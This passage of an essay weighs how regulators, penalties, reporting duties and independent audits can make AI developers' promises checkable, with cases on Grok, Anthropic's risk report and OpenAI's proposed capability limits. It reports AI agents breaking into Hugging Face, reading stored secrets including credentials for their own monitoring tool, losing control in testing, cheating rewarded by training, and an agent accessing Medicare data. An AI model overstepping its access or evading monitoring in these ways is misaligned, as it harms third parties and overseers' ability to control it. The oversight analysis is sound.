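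Ofcom could not apply the same pressure to xAI, which built Grok. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that Ofcom said on 3 February that the Online Safety Act limited its power to investigate images created by standalone chatbots and that its case did not cover xAI. Ofcom could examine only what X had done about the images on its social network. The pyramid is of little use against a company that the regulator has no power to punish. The ICO opened its own inquiry under data protection law.

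The European Commission also opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services and report on them every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, even though X had built the chatbot into its platform. In one report, X had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to Vergnolle, Grok then produced at least 23,000 such images.

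If the Commission agrees that X should have assessed Grok, it will object to X's reports as well as the images. The January 2026 restrictions can't correct those reports, and regulators who relied on the reports would have had a misleading picture of the platform. X might reply that it interpreted the law differently, since a chatbot made by another company doesn't obviously belong in a social network's risk report. Vergnolle examined how the two services fit together and rejects that interpretation.

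The Commission's treatment of X on other matters suggests that it can accept a company's plan without withdrawing an earlier penalty. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks. In July 2026, it approved X's plan for complying with EU rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Two months later, it was still ready to defend the fine in court, where the US government had sided with X, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

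That intervention makes the Commission's decisions even harder to interpret as a measure of trust. If the Commission is slow or lenient over Grok, it may have found X's restrictions convincing, or it may want to avoid a quarrel with Washington. A heavy fine could likewise be meant to show independence. The published reasons will be better evidence than the size of any penalty, especially if they explain how officials tested whether the restrictions worked.

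European lawmakers banned AI tools that undress people in images instead of relying on companies' promises. The ban took effect across the EU at the beginning of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are more useful than vigorous enforcement of existing ones. When the ban took effect, the Commission had still not decided the Grok case, and Ofcom's latest update, from October, contained no findings against X either.

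## Making a developer's promises checkable

A successful apology can leave users worse off if it restores their trust in a developer that hasn't changed how it tests its models. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of restrictions on AI, so a convincing apology could also weaken demand for oversight just after a failure had shown the need for it.

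Governments should aim for calibrated trust rather than simply more trust. A developer should be able to regain trust by fixing its problems, but not merely by apologising well.

Lasting distrust probably leads a company to admit fewer mistakes, because it gains nothing by admitting them if people will distrust it whatever it does. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one of the company's admissions, an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he thought slightly better of the company after reading the report. He had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

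That favourable judgment depended on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it", and readers of the report can't check whether it did. If outsiders could check, they could reward a company for candour with less risk of rewarding selective disclosure.

### When a penalty makes a promise informative

A penalty for breaking a promise can make the promise worth believing, but only if the penalty is the right size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being believed is worth 10 to a developer and that, as in the earlier illustration, reliable firms break 10 per cent of their promises and unreliable firms break 60 per cent. Without a penalty, both kinds of firm will promise, so an observer can't tell them apart by their promises.

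Now suppose that a firm must pay a penalty *F* whenever it breaks its promise. It gains by promising only if the penalty it expects to pay is less than 10:

- Reliable firm: 0.1*F* < 10, so *F* must be below 100
- Unreliable firm: 0.6*F* < 10, so *F* must be below about 17

If the penalty is between 17 and 100, only the reliable firm will make the promise. An observer who was 70 per cent sure that a firm was reliable can then be certain once it promises, and should expect it to keep its word 90 per cent of the time instead of 75. If the penalty is above 100, even the reliable firm won't promise, because it knows that it sometimes fails.

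These figures assume that somebody discovers every broken promise. If the chance of discovery is *d*, the firm expects to pay only *d* times the penalty, so the penalty has to be larger.

| Chance of discovery | Penalty that deters the unreliable firm | Penalty that also deters the reliable firm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 100 |
| 50% | 33 | 200 |
| 25% | 67 | 400 |
| 10% | 167 | 1,000 |

A penalty of 50 separates the two kinds of firm if the regulator discovers at least a third of broken promises. If it discovers only a quarter, both kinds will make the promise. The regulator could raise the penalty to make up for weak monitoring, but judges may hesitate to impose an enormous fine for a single breach, and a small company may be unable to pay it.

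Another solution is to fine a company less for breaches it reports itself. Suppose the regulator finds a quarter of hidden breaches and fines the company 240 for each one it finds, but only 50 for each one the company reports. Hiding a breach then costs 60 on average, so the company does better to report it and pay 50. Since every breach now costs 50, only the reliable firm will make the promise. The lower fine also answers the worry that companies will stop disclosing failures if they gain nothing by it. However, it works only for breaches the company knows about, and OpenAI learned of some of its June incidents two or three months late.

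### What outside auditors can verify

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts get secure access to a developer's private information, check its claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough to calibrate trust, because many important details are confidential for good reasons and most readers could not interpret them anyway.

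The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, including how it uses models internally and how managers make decisions about safety. In OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, for example, an evaluation of the model could have shown that it was good at hacking, but only internal messages and staff interviews could have shown that a warning had not reached the managers who restarted the test.

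Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more private information and covers more of the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A dishonest developer could therefore currently deceive an auditor who had checked many of its claims.

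Even a limited review can be useful. In May 2026, the evaluator METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed the more useful finding, that the company's reasoning was unreliable.

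Auditors also need to be independent, which current arrangements don't guarantee. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can distort what the public sees even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose auditors write ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and companies block three of those four. Readers would see seven reviews, only one of them unfavourable.

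To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. They also want a government-backed body to oversee the auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper's proposals would also restrict auditors, and PwC's favourable assessments of Facebook's privacy programme show what can go wrong without effective oversight.

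### Duties to report incidents and tell the truth

An auditor usually visits at an agreed time, whereas a reporting duty can reveal a failure soon after it happens. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all have rules for the most advanced models. The table gives their main terms for large developers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
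| Main test for the strictest duties | Over 10²⁶ operations in training and over $500 million in annual revenue | Similar to SB 53 | Over 10²⁵ operations in training |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| False information | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Penalises false statements | Penalises incorrect or misleading answers to the European Commission |
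| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and forbids it to mislead people about whether it is following that framework. This turns a voluntary promise into one that the state's attorney general can enforce. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

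The American fines look small compared with the penalties in the illustration. If being believed were worth $100 million to a developer, the penalty for a broken promise would have to be at least $167 million even if the state discovered every breach. The European maximum could be large enough. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, which would deter the unreliable firm if officials discovered a quarter of breaches, but not if they discovered a tenth. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum. A company caught breaking an American law would also lose customers and face lawsuits, on top of the fine.

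The reporting duties are also narrow. Under SB 53, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, but according to Constantin, they read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the tool monitoring them. Lawyers could disagree about whether that was deception. The agent that opened Medicare statistics in Australia probably did too little harm to trigger the duty.

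A lawsuit can reveal information that no reporting duty covers. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two figures may measure different things, and no court has tested the state's allegation. If the case continues, the state can demand OpenAI's records through the court.

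### Whether European rules reach unreleased models

The AI Act gives some support to Constantin's doubt about whether European reporting rules cover the model behind the Hugging Face breach. The Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market. OpenAI deactivated the model without releasing it, so it may never reach any market.

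The Act does seem to provide for some oversight before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it may learn this before the model has finished training. But this requirement does not clearly oblige the developer to report what the model did in a test.

This gap matters because a model can cause harm while it is still in testing, as the Hugging Face breach showed. California's law goes further by requiring large developers to send the state, normally every three months, a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

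### Employees and customers as a check

Employees may know about a broken promise before any auditor does. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report that they reasonably believe their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public or breaking the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had similar protection since August 2026.

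California's list does not mention private evaluators. This could matter in a case like that of Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. An employee who takes a concern to the outside expert best able to understand it may have less protection than one who takes it to a government office. Adding approved auditors to the list would help, provided they had to keep trade secrets confidential.

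Consumer law covers a different kind of promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. This standard fits a claim that a chatbot doesn't store private conversations better than it fits a promise about testing unreleased models, because few people choose a chatbot for its developer's testing policy. As Facebook's settlement showed, a company's first deception may lead only to an order to change its practices.

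### Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2"

In its August risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research enough to cross an early-warning threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic had updated the threshold since its previous report (*Risk Report*, 2026, contents page), so readers had to work out what had changed before they could compare the two reports.

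In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

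In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

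Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is only 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October as they had before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times as fast. Anthropic made a close and uncertain call look settled by leaving out its doubts.

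A ban on false statements would probably not catch this misleading emphasis, because Anthropic could point to its central estimate and METR agreed with its conclusion about the risk. An auditor can criticise misleading emphasis without proving that anyone broke the law. But METR could do so only because it was able to compare the public version with the private one, which public readers could not see.

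METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since publishing the details could worsen the problem under investigation, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests. METR conceded that readers had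 to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", so the audit partly replaced trust in Anthropic with trust in METR.

Showing a regulator the full evidence would reduce that problem without revealing the evidence to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest this for some audits. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to subpoena the company.

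The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, 113 days after the August report's cutoff date for Anthropic's models. If the models were improving twice as fast as before, they made more than seven months of progress at the old pace in that time. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't show that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind.

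### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to their models' capabilities. They would not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November.

Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 3 means that the model is roughly as uncertain about the next word fragment as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The Rupture Brief gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms,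 perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

OpenAI gave up some advantage by publishing these figures, because competitors can now see how far it has got. It also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for its disclosure and quoted others who did the same. As with Anthropic's risk report, candour gained the developer some goodwill, at least among people who follow the subject closely.

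The proposal itself is much harder to rely on. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In the illustration, both reliable and unreliable firms make a promise when there is no penalty for breaking it.

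Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that the measure had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One weakness of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, near 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. Kaplan also fears that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. OpenAI had found that such training sometimes rewarded the kind of cheating that led to the Hugging Face breach.

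Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how large this loophole might be. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best ones did (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would be true, especially if the companies put all their effort into methods that the limit still allowed.

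Outsiders would also struggle to check the figures. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.7 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.7 at Anthropic. A company could lower its standards by changing the test. An independent body that tested every company's models on its own secret collection of text would solve part of this problem. But the companies would have to let that body run their unreleased models, and the test would still miss whatever the models learned later in training.

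Kaplan's objections come from a competitor, but the main ones rest on published figures and on how the measure works. Kaplan also proposed independent testers and evaluators embedded within the companies, which neither of OpenAI's two essays did. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have, and that they will verify its safety practices and report incidents. This is also a promise, but it is easy to check because the evaluators will know whether Anthropic has given them access.

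### Binding rules or flexible commitments

The main argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. Anthropic made a similar point when it weakened its commitment to pause, and OpenAI makes one in its case for shared limits. Voluntary promises can also mislead. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their promises to the White House, warn that signing a commitment can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

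The same paper sets out the case for flexibility, which is that voluntary commitments let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal trouble, and follow the same policy in countries with different laws. The dispute over perplexity strengthens this case. If legislators had written Pachocki's yardstick into law in November, they might have pushed developers towards the training that Kaplan considers more dangerous, and legislatures usually correct mistakes more slowly than companies do.

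Brundage and colleagues want much stricter scrutiny, but accept that the most reliable audits aren't yet possible and that governments may lack the expertise to audit developers alone. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both relied heavily on policies they wrote themselves, now concede that developers need common standards. Kaplan adds that scrutiny by regulators might deter companies from gaming the measure.

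SB 53 combines the two approaches. The developer decides what to put in its safety framework, and the state can punish the developer for lying about whether it follows the framework. But the developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state could therefore punish a company that secretly ignored a promise to pause, but not one that openly withdrew it. The law also gives companies a reason to promise as little as they can.

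Whether a rule should be binding or voluntary depends on what it covers. Without first settling which measure of capability is best, governments could now require developers to report serious incidents, tell the truth about their tests, protect staff who raise concerns and admit auditors. They could also extend these duties to unreleased models. Limits on capability are less well understood, so developers could try them voluntarily first, provided that outsiders can see the results.

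For such voluntary promises, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies specify what they will do and what evidence would show that they have done it. Six months later, each company could publish what it had done about each commitment and whether the commitment had changed what it did.
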